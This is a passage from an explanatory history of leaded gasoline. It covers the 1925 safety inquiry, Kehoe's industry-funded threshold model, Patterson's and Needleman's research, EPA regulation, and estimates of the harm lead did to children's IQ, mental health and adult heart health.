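This was careful work for 1925. Each man received a random number, and only the doctor who took his job history knew what he had been exposed to. That doctor removed buttons from the men's clothes if the buttons identified an employer. Laboratory staff spent about 600 hours at the microscope. Leake included the factory workers to check that his methods could detect lead poisoning in men still well enough to work, and they did. Anyone whom leaded gasoline had made ill might have quit, so his team also asked every subject about rumors of injury and followed up the few they heard. One supposed victim had died of appendicitis, and another worked in a golf-stick factory that did not use leaded gasoline.

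The most doubtful case was that of a night worker who filled 50 to 70 cars with leaded gasoline before dawn. A hose had splashed at least two quarts over his face and clothes, and doctors who saw him twelve days later found that his field of vision had narrowed. Leake found no evidence that lead was responsible.

The committee thought leaded gasoline had probably raised the amount of lead in the garage workers' stools, since the more heavily exposed half excreted more. The blood results were less clear. Leake's team called the extra stippling in red blood cells questionable because it hardly varied with exposure, while the committee saw a very slight increase among the most exposed.

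Dust swept from the two garages that used unleaded gasoline contained 0.2 to 2.4 milligrams of lead per gram, while dust from the two that used leaded gasoline contained 3.4 to more than 22. The committee said that the data were too incomplete to show whether leaded gasoline had increased the exposure to dust. There were only eleven samples, and the air measurements did not follow the same pattern, but the difference in the dust was a strong reason to collect more samples.

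On 17 January 1926 the committee reported that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline, as long as it was properly regulated. A second conference, which Hamilton attended, adopted the report unanimously two days later.

### What the study could not detect

Leake's team could reasonably expect to find men with obvious lead poisoning if it was common, but could not rule out a lower rate. When none of *n* people shows an effect, the true rate may still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Leake had 134 men exposed to leaded gasoline, so the rate of poisoning among such men could have been as high as about 2.2%, or one in 45.

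The men's exposure was also a poor guide to later exposure, because within a few years almost every car on American streets would be burning leaded gasoline. The men had typically been around it for about two years, and it had never made up more than 5% of the gasoline sold in Dayton or Cincinnati, so drivers there mostly breathed exhaust from unleaded fuel.

No child took part, and the doctors looked for things such as anemia, stomach pain and weak wrists. Low doses of lead do not usually give a child any of these. They do diffuse harm, which appears only as a slightly lower average in a large group. Suppose Leake had given intelligence tests to children instead, in groups the size of his two groups of drivers. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15 points, the uncertainty in the difference between the groups would have been:

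15 × √(1/36 + 1/77) ≈ 3 points

A difference must be about 2.8 times that large, or 8 to 9 points, to have an 80% chance of being detected. To detect a 3-point difference, he would have needed almost 400 children in each group.

He would also have needed a way to tell which children had absorbed more lead. The team's chemists measured lead in stool, not blood. They had to burn and repeatedly purify whole stool samples, and they warned that a single result might be wrong by 0.1 milligram. According to Mielke and colleagues, methods that could measure suitably small amounts of lead became widely available only in the late 1960s and early 1970s.

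The inquiry also had no lead-free people to compare with the drivers. Kehoe had told the 1925 conference that, to his surprise, men who had never worked with leaded gasoline were excreting lead too. Leake's chemists found lead in laboratory staff in Washington, and he learned from other cities that many homes got their water through lead pipes. Comparing drivers with such people could show only what gasoline had added so far, not whether the amount everyone already carried was harmless.

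### What the companies knew

The companies knew that undiluted tetraethyl lead (TEL) was killing people. DuPont knew that Bayway was unsafe a month before the deaths there, and all three companies kept selling TEL even though nobody had properly studied the exhaust. They had no hidden evidence that small amounts of lead were damaging children's brains, which nobody could have shown in 1925.

They could also have worked out how much lead was at stake. At two to four grams of TEL per gallon, treating the 12 billion gallons that Kettering mentioned would use roughly 15,000 to 30,000 metric tons of lead a year. With the instruments of the time, they could at least have begun to trace where it went. But the committee relied on a test by the Ethyl Corporation's laboratory, which found only 30% of the lead in the exhaust and concluded that the rest "must have remained in the engine". Hunt used the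 company's figures to tentatively estimate the lead in street air. By Kovarik's account, measurements published in 1961 were more than 100 times higher. Much heavier use of leaded gasoline must explain part of that gap, but an engine cannot go on storing most of the lead in its fuel for years.

The committee warned that wider use might create "conditions very different from those studied by us", and that even slight storage of lead in the body might eventually cause chronic diseases "of a less obvious character". It said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged Cumming to ask Congress for money to continue it. One member, Charles-Edward Winslow of Yale, also wanted an intensive search for less poisonous additives.

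The Public Health Service drafted rules for the states to adopt. The rules covered factories, mixing stations, distribution and garages, and limited TEL to one part per 1,260 parts gasoline. Kovarik found that nobody acted on either of the research recommendations, and independent work stalled for about 40 years. In January 1959 a committee advising the Service met to consider letting refiners raise the maximum dose from three cubic centimeters per gallon to four. Their preparatory reading included the proceedings of the 1925 conference and Leake's study of 252 men.

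## How leaded gasoline was defended and then withdrawn

Between the 1926 federal report and the mid-1960s, most new research on lead in ordinary people came from one laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. Robert Kehoe, the physiologist who had looked after the Dayton workers, ran it. Nriagu (1998) reports in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* that the lead industry built the laboratory, financed most of its research and paid Kehoe's salary, apart from one dollar a year from the university. Kehoe was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation.

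At the 1925 conference, Kehoe promised on the companies' behalf that they would stop selling leaded gasoline at once if anyone showed it was "an actual hazard", but said nobody should discard so useful a product "on the basis of opinion". Asking for data was reasonable, and Kehoe spent the next forty years collecting it. But under these terms the public would go on breathing lead until somebody proved it harmful. The Public Health Service also took Kehoe's advice that the industry should pay for any further studies, so critics had to supply proof that hardly anyone outside the industry had the money to look for.

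### Kehoe's threshold model

Kehoe argued that lead is a natural part of the body, that people excrete about as much as they take in, and that it does no harm until its level in the blood passes a threshold. He explained this view in full in lectures in 1960, published as *The Metabolism of Lead in Man in Health and Disease* (Kehoe, 1961).

To show that lead was natural, his laboratory analyzed soil, water, tree bark, cocoa pods and coral from places far from industry, and found some lead almost everywhere. The finding was correct, but it did not show how much of the lead in an American's body was natural. Virgin soils from Mexico and Sarawak contained at most 30 milligrams of lead per kilogram, while city soils around Cincinnati contained up to 360.

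Ten healthy adults provided a duplicate of everything they ate and drank, along with all their urine and feces, so that their lead intake could be compared with their excretion. On average, their food contained 0.21 milligrams of lead a day, their feces 0.22, and their urine 0.03. Kehoe estimated that they absorbed about 0.02 milligrams a day from the air. He concluded that adults stay in equilibrium with their surroundings.

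By these averages, people were losing about 0.02 milligrams a day more than they took in, which would come to about 220 milligrams over 30 years. Kehoe put the lead in a whole adult body at 100 to 400 milligrams. An error that small in the daily figures could hide a lifetime's accumulation, and Kehoe admitted that any slow build-up had been "too small to detect".

The threshold came from cases of lead poisoning, which in Kehoe's experience did not occur below about 80 µg/dL of lead in the blood. To find out how much lead a person would have to take in to reach that level, he had four volunteers swallow a lead solution with their meals.

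| Volunteer | Lead added per day | Total swallowed per day | Kehoe's estimate of the time to reach 80 µg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| S.W. | 0.3 mg | 0.6 mg | No measurable rise in the blood |
| M.R. | 1 mg | 1.3 mg | 7.5 to 9 years |
| E.B. | 2 mg | 2.4 mg | About 4 years |
| I.F. | 3 mg | 3.3 mg | About 8 months |

M.R. continued for four years, swallowing 1,971 milligrams of lead and retaining 118. Kehoe stopped the experiments short of the threshold and projected the rest from the curves. He decided that an adult could safely swallow 0.6 milligrams a day for life, about twice the usual amount. Kehoe estimated that S.W. was storing 8 milligrams a year on that dose, enough to triple the lead in his body in 25 years. He still called the risk negligible because some ordinary Americans already carried that much.

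The typical American had about 30 µg/dL of lead in the blood, well below Kehoe's threshold of 80, and he concluded that the public's absorption of lead was "attended by no hazard". But the threshold was for illness that a doctor could diagnose. Kehoe also applied it to infants and small children, although his volunteers were adults and he did not test whether lower levels affected learning or behavior.

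Kehoe's comparison groups were a more basic problem. The first was men at the Dayton plant who did not handle TEL, as Needleman (1998) recounts in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*. They had lead in their bodies too, and Kehoe took this as evidence that lead in the body was normal. When critics objected that the plant had contaminated them, he went to a farming village in Mexico and found lead there as well. Kehoe knew that the villagers cooked in lead-glazed pots, but he thought that old, seasoned pots released very little lead.

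Kehoe repeated the mistake on a larger scale in 1955, when his laboratory tested 478 drivers, traffic officers, parking attendants and others who worked around cars. Their blood lead averaged 32 µg/dL, close to the level in people with no special exposure, and only the garage mechanics were notably higher, at 38. He inferred that exhaust mattered little. But his "normal" subjects breathed the same city air and ate the same food, so the two groups would also have looked alike if lead from exhaust had reached everyone.

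### Patterson's new baseline

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to the subject while working out the age of the Earth. Uranium slowly turns into lead, so the proportions of different kinds of lead atom in a rock or meteorite can be used to calculate its age. His measurements kept going wrong because lead from the chemicals, glassware and air contaminated the samples. He built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water, and made everyone in it wear gowns and masks.

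Suppose one sample contains 1 unit of lead, another contains 5, and handling adds 50 to each. Staff at an ordinary laboratory will measure 51 and 55 and conclude that clean and polluted samples are much the same. Kehoe had listed Pacific seawater at 0.02 milligrams of lead per litre, the lowest concentration his method could detect. Later measurements under clean conditions were roughly a thousand times lower.

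In 1965 Patterson published a long article, *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man*. Scientists had been using "normal" for both common and natural levels of lead, and he insisted on separating the two. Everyone alive had been exposed to industrial lead, so he could not measure the natural level in people directly. He estimated it from the abundance of lead in the Earth's crust and from the way the body handles chemically similar metals, such as calcium and barium. His estimate was about 2 milligrams of lead in an adult body, compared with about 200 in a typical American. He estimated the natural level in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre, while the air of American cities held more than 1, about 2,000 times as much.

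These estimates changed the meaning of Kehoe's own figures. The average American's blood lead was a little over a third of the level at which Kehoe expected poisoning, which he considered a comfortable margin. But if the natural level was a hundredth of the average, lead in people had already risen a hundredfold, and a further rise of less than threefold would reach Kehoe's poisoning level. Patterson also rejected the threshold, arguing that a poison's effects increase continuously with the dose and that obvious poisoning is only the extreme end. According to Nriagu, Patterson concluded that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult".

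Kehoe, one of the journal's referees, recommended publication so that Patterson could display his faults in public, and called him "woefully ignorant" of the biology. Kehoe accepted that industry had added lead to people's bodies, but he thought the body could cope with it. Patterson answered that a few thousand years was far too short for humans to have evolved a defense. Kehoe had a point about illness, because Patterson had no direct evidence that ordinary exposure was hurting anyone. But Kehoe had long reassured people that the lead in their bodies was natural, and Patterson had good grounds for saying that nearly all of it was industrial.

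Polar ice gave better evidence for the baseline. Each year's snow buries the dust of the year before, so deeper layers are older. In 1969 Patterson and two colleagues, Masayo Murozumi and Tsaihwa Chow, reported that Greenland ice from about 800 BC contained less than 0.001 micrograms of lead per kilogram, while snow from 1965 contained more than 0.2. Lead had risen slowly with smelting and then steeply after 1940, as the use of leaded gasoline grew. In Antarctica, far from most of the world's cars, it had risen only to about 0.02. Patterson later found very little lead in tuna caught far out at sea and in ancient human remains, which supported his 1965 estimate. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) reports that the lead content of Arctic snow dropped rapidly after American cars began to need unleaded fuel in 1975.

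### The Senate hearings and the industry's response

In June 1966 Kehoe and Patterson testified a week apart before Senator Edmund Muskie's subcommittee on pollution. Kehoe said there was "not the slightest evidence" that motorists or traffic policemen were taking in more lead from the air than in 1937. In his Cincinnati measurements, lead in the air had fallen since the war. Needleman objects that Kehoe's laboratory took more of its early samples near factories, which could by itself produce a decline in the measurements. Patterson told the senators that a separate federal network had recorded an increase in the same city. Asked whether other doctors shared his certainty, Kehoe said few would be as certain as he was, but he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive".

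By his own account, Patterson suffered professionally for his position. In a 1992 letter to Needleman, he recalled that visitors from the Ethyl Corporation offered him research money in the hope of favorable results, that he then lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and that trustees of his university tried to have him dismissed. It is hard to check how these events were connected. Needleman admired Patterson and had himself fought the lead industry, so his portrait of the two men calls for some caution, but the quotations from the hearings are on the public record.

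The Lead Industries Association, the producers' trade body, answered a critical magazine issue with advice from its public relations firm, Hill and Knowlton, according to a memo to its directors, *"Scientist and Citizen" Publication Report on Lead Intoxication and LIA's Reaction* (Lead Industries Association, 1968). In April 1969 the board resolved to "keep attention focused on old, leaded paint" as the source of childhood lead poisoning, as Mielke and colleagues report. The argument was effective because paint was a real and serious source.

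The industry also influenced official science. In 1970 the new EPA paid the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence on airborne lead. According to Needleman, no member of the Academy's committee had worked on the subject. The Academy passed over Patterson and had employees of DuPont and Ethyl draft parts of the report. The committee found no conclusive evidence that airborne lead below 2 micrograms per cubic metre added to the lead in people's blood.

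### Needleman's study of children's teeth

Patterson had shown that people carried far more lead than was natural, but not that the lead harmed them. Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist and pediatrician, looked for harm in children who seemed well. A blood test reflects only recent exposure, so he used baby teeth, which store lead for years.

Needleman and his colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1979. They had collected teeth from more than 2,000 first- and second-grade pupils in two towns near Boston, and gave detailed tests to 58 children with high tooth lead and 100 with low. The high-lead group had an average IQ of about 102, roughly 4.5 points below the low-lead group. The gap persisted after the researchers allowed for the parents' IQ, the mother's education and other family differences. Teachers, who did not know the lead results, rated 2,146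 children and described those with more lead as more distractible and disorganized.

The groups were small for an effect of this size. With the usual spread of IQ scores, the uncertainty in the difference is about 2.5 points, and the raw gap was less than twice that. Needleman's choices about which children to include and which family differences to adjust for therefore mattered a good deal. Claire Ernhart, a psychologist who had done her own research on lead, criticized both choices, and in 1983 an EPA panel at first judged the study inconclusive. The agency accepted the finding after Needleman reanalyzed the data.

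In 1991 Ernhart and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, accused him of scientific misconduct. They had examined his data as expert witnesses for companies defending a lawsuit over lead waste. The University of Pittsburgh held a public hearing in 1992 and cleared him, though its panel criticized how he had described his selection of children. Federal investigators also found errors but no misconduct, and he published a correction in 1994. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, write that further studies confirmed his conclusions.

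### The catalytic converter and the health rule

By the time Needleman published, American refiners were already selling unleaded gasoline because of the catalytic converter. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required deep cuts in carbon monoxide and unburned fuel from new cars. A converter reduces both by passing the exhaust over platinum, where these gases react with oxygen. Lead coats the platinum and stops the reactions. The EPA therefore ordered gas stations to offer fuel with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon, at a time when leaded gasoline contained up to 4 grams.

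That order protected the converter but let older cars keep burning leaded fuel. A second rule, written to protect health, limited the lead in gasoline as a whole. Kenneth Bridbord, a physician just out of training, and David Hanson, in his first full-time job, did much of the work on it. According to their partisan but detailed account, a lobbyist for an additive maker offered Hanson a better-paid job, and an industry delegation told the head of the EPA that lead was an essential mineral.

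The EPA's first proposal, in February 1972, relied on a formula linking lead in the air to lead in the blood. Both independent scientists and the industry found fault with it. Bridbord then rebuilt the case around dust. Soil and dust near busy roads contained thousands of parts per million of lead, and small children swallowed it. He and Hanson left out Patterson's work, partly because it did not show how much harm a given amount of gasoline lead caused, and partly because the industry had spent years attacking it.

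Other departments opposed the rule. The health secretary, Elliot Richardson, wrote that there was "no firm evidence" that lead from gasoline harmed the general public. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued to force a decision, and in October 1973 a court gave the EPA 30 days to make one. The final rule aimed to cut lead emissions by 60 to 65% between 1971 and 1980.

The Ethyl Corporation challenged the EPA's limits on lead in gasoline, and in January 1975 a three-judge appeals panel struck them down. In March 1976 the full court reversed that decision by five votes to four. The majority held that the law allowed the EPA to act on a significant risk, without waiting for proof that people had already been harmed. This overturned the principle Kehoe had laid down in 1925. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

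### Blood lead falls with gasoline lead

A national health survey took blood samples from Americans between 1976 and 1980. Over those four years, the use of lead in gasoline fell by about half, and the average blood lead level fell by 37%, from 14.6 to 9.2 µg/dL. The two tracked each other closely from month to month. The drop in blood lead was larger than the EPA's models had predicted, and it was hard to reconcile with the industry's claim that gasoline contributed very little.

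Other sources of lead, including the solder in food cans, were declining too, so a fall in blood lead in one country cannot prove that gasoline was the cause. The international evidence is stronger. Angrand and colleagues describe an analysis of 17 studies from five continents in which the typical correlation between gasoline lead and blood lead was 0.94. Their own review adds 38 reports, including some exceptions. In Christchurch, New Zealand, blood lead fell between 1978 and 1984 while the lead in gasoline stayed the same, perhaps because exposure from other sources fell or laboratory methods improved. In Mumbai, the lead in each litre fell by half and blood lead hardly changed, but people were burning about twice as much gasoline.

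The survey arrived in time to save the rule. The Reagan administration had been considering relaxing the limits, and the EPA tightened them instead. Joel Schwartz, an analyst at the agency, then led a study of the costs and benefits of cutting lead from 1.10 to 0.10 grams per leaded gallon. It appeared in 1985 and gave these estimates for 1986:

| Effect of the tighter limit | Value in 1986 (millions of 1983 dollars) |
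|---|---|
| Less high blood pressure and heart disease in adults | 5,897 |
| Less car maintenance | 914 |
| Less medical care and special teaching for children | 600 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Extra cost of refining | −608 |

The blood pressure research was new and open to dispute, but even without it, benefits exceeded costs by about three to one. Savings on spark plugs, exhaust systems and oil changes alone would have covered the cost of the change. The limit of 0.10 grams took effect in January 1986. Leaded road fuel made up less than 1% of sales when it was banned in 1996.

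### Health evidence or the converter?

Mielke says lead was removed because it destroyed catalytic converters, while Angrand and colleagues cite both this damage and the poisoning of children. The main reason depends on the period, and until about 1980 lead use fell mostly because of converters. The health rule limited the average lead content of all gasoline, leaded and unleaded, so refiners could meet much of the target by selling unleaded fuel to drivers as they bought cars with converters. With an average of 0.5 grams per gallon and half of sales unleaded, each leaded gallon could still contain one gram.

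The 1985 cut, by contrast, applied to the leaded fuel that older cars were still burning. It was partly meant to protect catalytic converters, because many drivers were putting cheaper leaded gasoline into cars that needed unleaded. But the blood survey and the research on children gave the EPA its main reason to remove 91% of the remaining lead within a year. Without that evidence, leaded gasoline would probably still have disappeared from American roads as old cars wore out, but years later and after exposing many more children.

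The Soviet Union began removing lead from gasoline in the late 1960s, before any country required catalytic converters, so converters cannot explain the earliest withdrawals. Health evidence also carried more weight in poorer countries, many of which did not require converters. The UN Environment Programme and the World Health Organization led the campaign in those countries, and it ended when Algeria stopped selling leaded gasoline in 2021. By then the average American's blood lead was below 1 µg/dL, about a thirtieth of the level that Kehoe had called normal.

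## How much harm leaded gasoline did

Leaded gasoline did most of its harm by affecting almost everyone slightly, whereas Kehoe had looked for illness that a doctor could diagnose. According to the review *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, a national survey from 1976 to 1980 found that 99.8% of American children between six months and five years old had more than 5 µg/dL of lead in their blood, and nearly 80% had more than 10 µg/dL. American health officials now recommend action at 3.5 µg/dL. The review's estimate of the pre-industrial level is 0.016 µg/dL.

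Screening programs between 1972 and 1975 found that 2% of the children they tested had blood lead above 80 µg/dL, Kehoe's threshold for poisoning. Old paint probably explains many of those readings. Gasoline matters more as an explanation for ordinary readings, because exhaust reached children who had no peeling paint at home.

### How lead damages a developing brain

Lead harms the brain partly because it resembles calcium. In the body, both exist as ions with the same electric charge, and they are close enough in size for lead to fit many of the channels and proteins that normally handle calcium. When an electrical pulse reaches the end of a nerve cell, calcium flows in through channels in the membrane and makes the cell release a chemical messenger to its neighbor. Lead blocks some of these channels, so each pulse releases less of the messenger and the neighboring cell receives a weaker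 signal. Lead that gets inside the cell also binds to proteins that respond to calcium, and can trigger a release when no pulse has arrived, which adds noise to the signal.

Lead does the most damage in early childhood. A young brain forms many more connections than it keeps, and those that carry regular signals tend to survive. Lead blocks the NMDA receptor, a protein that helps strengthen a connection when the cells on both sides are active together. It therefore disrupts the brain's connections as they form, and a later fall in blood lead does not undo the change. *Lead Toxicity in Children* (2020), a review of research on exposed children, describes the effects on development as permanent and often without symptoms.

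### IQ loss at low and high exposure

By 2000 many studies had linked blood lead above 10 µg/dL to lower IQ, as Needleman's work on baby teeth had suggested in 1979. Few had included enough children with lower blood lead to show how it affected them. *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (2005), by Lanphear, Hornung, Needleman and colleagues, combined seven studies that had followed children from birth or infancy. The 1,333 children lived in four American cities, Mexico City, Yugoslavia and the Australian town of Port Pirie.

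The team compared each child's IQ with the blood lead measured closest to the test. It allowed for the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight, the study site, and a score for how much stimulation the home offered. A logarithmic curve fitted the results better than a straight line:

IQ points lost = 2.70 × ln(higher blood lead ÷ lower blood lead)

If a child's level rises from 2.4 to 10 µg/dL, the ratio is 4.17 and its natural logarithm is 1.43, so the loss is 3.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 5.3).

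| Rise in blood lead (µg/dL) | IQ points lost | Points lost per µg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 to 10 | 3.9 | 0.51 |
| 10 to 20 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 20 to 30 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

Each additional microgram of lead per deciliter of blood did more damage at low exposure than at high, the opposite of what Kehoe's threshold implied. The exact slope at low levels is uncertain because only 103 of the children had never tested at 7.5 µg/dL or above. Among them, IQ fell by 2.94 points per µg/dL, with a confidence interval of 0.71 to 5.16. The formula also cannot hold at the very lowest levels. It would give a further loss of 13.5 points as blood lead rose from the pre-industrial level of 0.016 µg/dL to 2.4 µg/dL, which is far outside the range of the researchers' data.

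In 2019 Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues reported two mistakes in the analysis's Boston data in *Erratum*. They had used scores from one part of the IQ test instead of the full test, and an arithmetic error had made the early blood lead readings 2 µg/dL too high. The second mistake did not affect the main results, which used the later reading. The figures above are from the original analysis. The corrected estimates differ slightly, and the US Environmental Protection Agency was among those who concluded that the errors did not change the scientific findings.

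### A small average loss and a clinical cut-off

One child's score can vary by about 3.9 points from one test to the next. *Brain Tax* (Holtcamp, 2012) notes that many studies call such small effects "clinically insignificant", but a drop of that size in the average moves many children below a clinical cut-off.

IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and doctors usually look for a score below about 70 when they diagnose intellectual disability. The share of children below that line is:

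share below 70 = Φ((70 − average) ÷ 15)

Here Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a point a given number of standard deviations from the average. With an average of 100, 2.3% of children score below 70, or about 23,000 in a million. If every child loses 3.9 points, the average falls to 96.1 and the share below 70 rises to 4.1%, or about 41,000 in a million. A drop of about a quarter of a standard deviation in the average therefore raises the number of children below 70 by 80%. The number above 130 falls from about 23,000 to 12,000.

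Publishers periodically rescale IQ tests to return the average to 100, so a loss shared by a whole generation does not show up in the scores. Researchers could find it only by comparing children who had absorbed different amounts of lead.

### Confounding and publication bias

Comparing such children is difficult because poor families more often live beside busy roads or in old houses with flaking paint, where children are exposed to more lead, and their children also do worse on tests for other reasons. Ernhart (2006), in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children*, raised this problem with the pooled analysis, as she had with Needleman's study. She objected that the team had chosen the blood test taken around the time of the IQ test because it had the strongest association with IQ, and suggested that the association might partly reflect family circumstances that the analysis had not controlled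 for well.

Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that the investigators, originally including Ernhart, had agreed beforehand to use the measure of blood lead that best predicted IQ. Picking the strongest association can still exaggerate it slightly, even when everyone agrees to do so in advance, but this cannot have mattered much here because the four available measures gave similar results. The reply does not rule out confounding, however. Van Landingham (2020) reanalyzed the same seven groups of children and argued that differences between families might exceed or obscure the reported effect of lead below 5 µg/dL.

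A much larger review, *How Much Would Reducing Lead Exposure Improve Children’s Learning* (Crawfurd, Todd and colleagues, 2023), gathered 286 estimates, from 47 studies, of how test scores change with blood lead. The meta-analysis, from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, found that scores fell by an average of 0.23 standard deviations for each one-unit increase in the natural log of blood lead.

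They also found signs of publication bias, the tendency for studies that find an effect to be published more often. Small studies reported larger effects than big ones, and suspiciously many results were only just statistically significant. After the researchers adjusted for publication bias and for measured differences between families, the drop was 0.12. They then estimated that unmeasured family differences might explain about a third of the association.

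Applied to the same child, going from 2.4 to 10 µg/dL, these figures give:

| Basis for the estimate | IQ points lost |
|---|---|
| Average of the 47 studies before corrections | 4.9 |
| Lanphear and colleagues | 3.9 |
| Crawfurd and colleagues, after corrections | 2.6 |
| The same, less a third for unmeasured family differences | 1.7 |

The figure in the last row may be too low. Crawfurd and colleagues also reviewed a few natural experiments, in which circumstances outside families' control exposed some children to more lead than others. In all of them, estimates based on those circumstances showed a larger effect than a simple comparison of the same children. The simple comparisons may understate the effect because one blood test is a poor record of several years' exposure, and random error in measuring exposure makes a real effect look smaller. Natural experiments have their own weaknesses,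 and journals may favor those with striking results, so they don't prove that the largest estimates are right.

Despite all of this, the finding that lead lowers children's intelligence at the levels common in the 1970s still holds. The size of the loss is uncertain by a factor of about two, and by more below 5 µg/dL. Newer studies continue to find an association at modern exposures. ECHO's *Early-Life Airborne Lead Exposure Associated With Lower IQ and Self-Control* describes a study of more than 3,000 American children that estimated lead in the air at their home addresses instead of using blood tests. The study found lower IQ among the more exposed children, but the researchers cautioned that other chemicals in the air might have contributed.

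### The count of lost IQ points

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that lead had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or an average of 2.6 per person. They took blood lead levels from national surveys of 11,616 young children between 1976 and 2016. No such surveys existed for earlier years, so they estimated levels back to 1940 from the country's use of leaded gasoline, using the relationship between the two from 1976 to 1993. They sorted each year's children into seven ranges of blood lead and multiplied the number in each range by the IQ loss expected per child.

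For that last step they used a conversion that Gould derived in *Childhood Lead Poisoning* (2009) from the pooled analysis, before that analysis was corrected. Gould also valued each IQ point at $17,815 in lifetime earnings, in 2006 dollars. At that value, losing 3.9 points costs a child about $69,000.

Americans born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 IQ points each. More than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had blood lead levels above 5 µg/dL in early childhood. In the 1976 to 1980 survey, Black children aged three to five averaged 20.8 µg/dL, compared with 14.9 for white children. McFarland and colleagues expect the total national loss to fall to 709 million points by 2030 because the most exposed generations are dying, not because anyone is recovering.

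The paper claims that the 7.4 IQ points lost by the most exposed children could move people who score below 85 into the range of intellectual disability, below 70. That is true only of children who would otherwise have scored between 70 and about 77.

The total also depends on the effect size estimated in the pooled analysis. Using the corrected estimate from Crawfurd and colleagues would reduce the total from 824 million points to about 550 million, and taking off another third would leave about 370 million. These adjustments are crude, but even the lowest figure is more than one point per American.

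### How much of the loss came from gasoline

The 824 million points cover all the lead in children's blood, including lead from paint, pipes and food as well as gasoline. McFarland and colleagues say gasoline was the main source from the 1940s to the late 1980s, and they used gasoline sales to predict blood lead levels before 1976. But their equation still predicts that 13% of children would have levels above 5 µg/dL if gasoline use were zero.

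Because the curve is steeper at low levels, gasoline's share of the loss depends on which source of lead is removed first. Suppose a child has 15 µg/dL, of which 12 came from gasoline and 3 from everything else. Removing the gasoline lead first would bring the level down to 3 and, by the formula, save 4.3 IQ points. Removing the other lead first would bring it down to 12 and save just 0.6, but removing that same lead after the gasoline lead was gone would save much more. The natural comparison for judging the decision to sell leaded gasoline is a world that still had lead paint and lead pipes but had no lead in its fuel.

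The example roughly matches what happened. Angrand and colleagues, citing the earlier of the two international reviews, report that average blood lead fell to about 3 µg/dL in most places that removed all lead from gasoline. Part of that drop may have come from reductions in other sources of lead.

### Mental disorders and old age

In a 2024 study, McFarland, Reuben and Hauer attributed 151 million cases of mental disorder over 75 years to lead. UVA Today's *Generation X Is in the Bullseye for Lead Exposure* (2025) reports that the team again combined blood surveys with gasoline sales to estimate Americans' blood lead levels in early childhood. The disorders included attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, anxiety, depression, psychosis and antisocial behavior, the last of which bears on the dispute over lead and crime. Reuben, a psychologist, said the cases "would not have existed" if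 lead had not been added to gasoline.

He overstates what the method can show, because blood surveys measure lead from every source. The 151 million figure also counts cases, and one person can have several disorders, so the number of people lead made ill could be smaller. The estimate assumes that lead causes the symptoms associated with it. Family differences could complicate that assumption, as they do in the IQ research, since poverty is itself linked to depression and behavior problems. The figure is probably best read as a sign of how large the effect could be.

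The team also estimated a small change in the population's personality, with people who had absorbed more lead as children being slightly more neurotic and less conscientious as adults. Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024) identifies Generation X, the children of the late 1960s and the 1970s, as the most exposed. Reuben had earlier followed people in Dunedin, New Zealand, from childhood to midlife. Those exposed to more lead as children tended to end up in jobs of slightly lower status than their parents', and he attributed about 40% of this decline to lost IQ.

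The most exposed Americans are now reaching the ages when memory begins to fail. Reuben told UVA Today that he expects more dementia among them, but that researchers are still evaluating the risk. In a conference abstract cited by *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide*, Brown and colleagues linked high lead in the air between 1960 and 1974 to memory problems half a century later. Unlike air measurements, baby teeth can show how much lead an individual child absorbed. Hickman and colleagues used them in a 2026 *Neurology* study of cognition about sixty years later.

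### Heart disease in adults

Lead also damages the heart and blood vessels, putting adults at risk as well as children. Bellinger (2011), in *The Protean Toxicities of Lead*, lists several ways lead may raise blood pressure. It harms the kidneys, which control how much salt and water the body keeps, and disturbs a hormone system that tightens the blood vessels. It also causes oxidative stress, a form of chemical damage to cells, and reduces nitric oxide, a gas that relaxes the vessel walls.

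Lead's effect on blood pressure is small for any one person. A meta-analysis that Bellinger cites found that systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, rose by 1.0 millimeter of mercury each time blood lead doubled. The average American's blood lead has halved about four times since the late 1970s. If the relationship is causal and holds across that range, this decline lowered average systolic pressure by about 4 millimeters. Research since the EPA's 1985 cost study has mostly supported the link, though not in every group of people.

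The association with deaths is stronger. Menke and colleagues followed 13,946 American adults whose blood lead was below 10 µg/dL at the start of the 12-year study. After adjustment for smoking, income, diabetes and many other factors, those in the top third for blood lead, above about 3.6 µg/dL, died at a rate 25% higher than those in the bottom third. Their death rate was 60% higher for cardiovascular disease and 2.5 times as high for stroke, though the stroke figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 5.3.

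A blood test may miss much of the exposure that matters, because it does not measure the lead stored in bone. In a study of 868 older American men, lead in the kneecap predicted who would die over the next nine years, but lead in the blood did not. Men in the top third for kneecap lead died at 2.5 times the rate of those in the bottom third. Someone who breathed leaded exhaust in 1970 could therefore have a raised risk long after their blood lead returned to normal.

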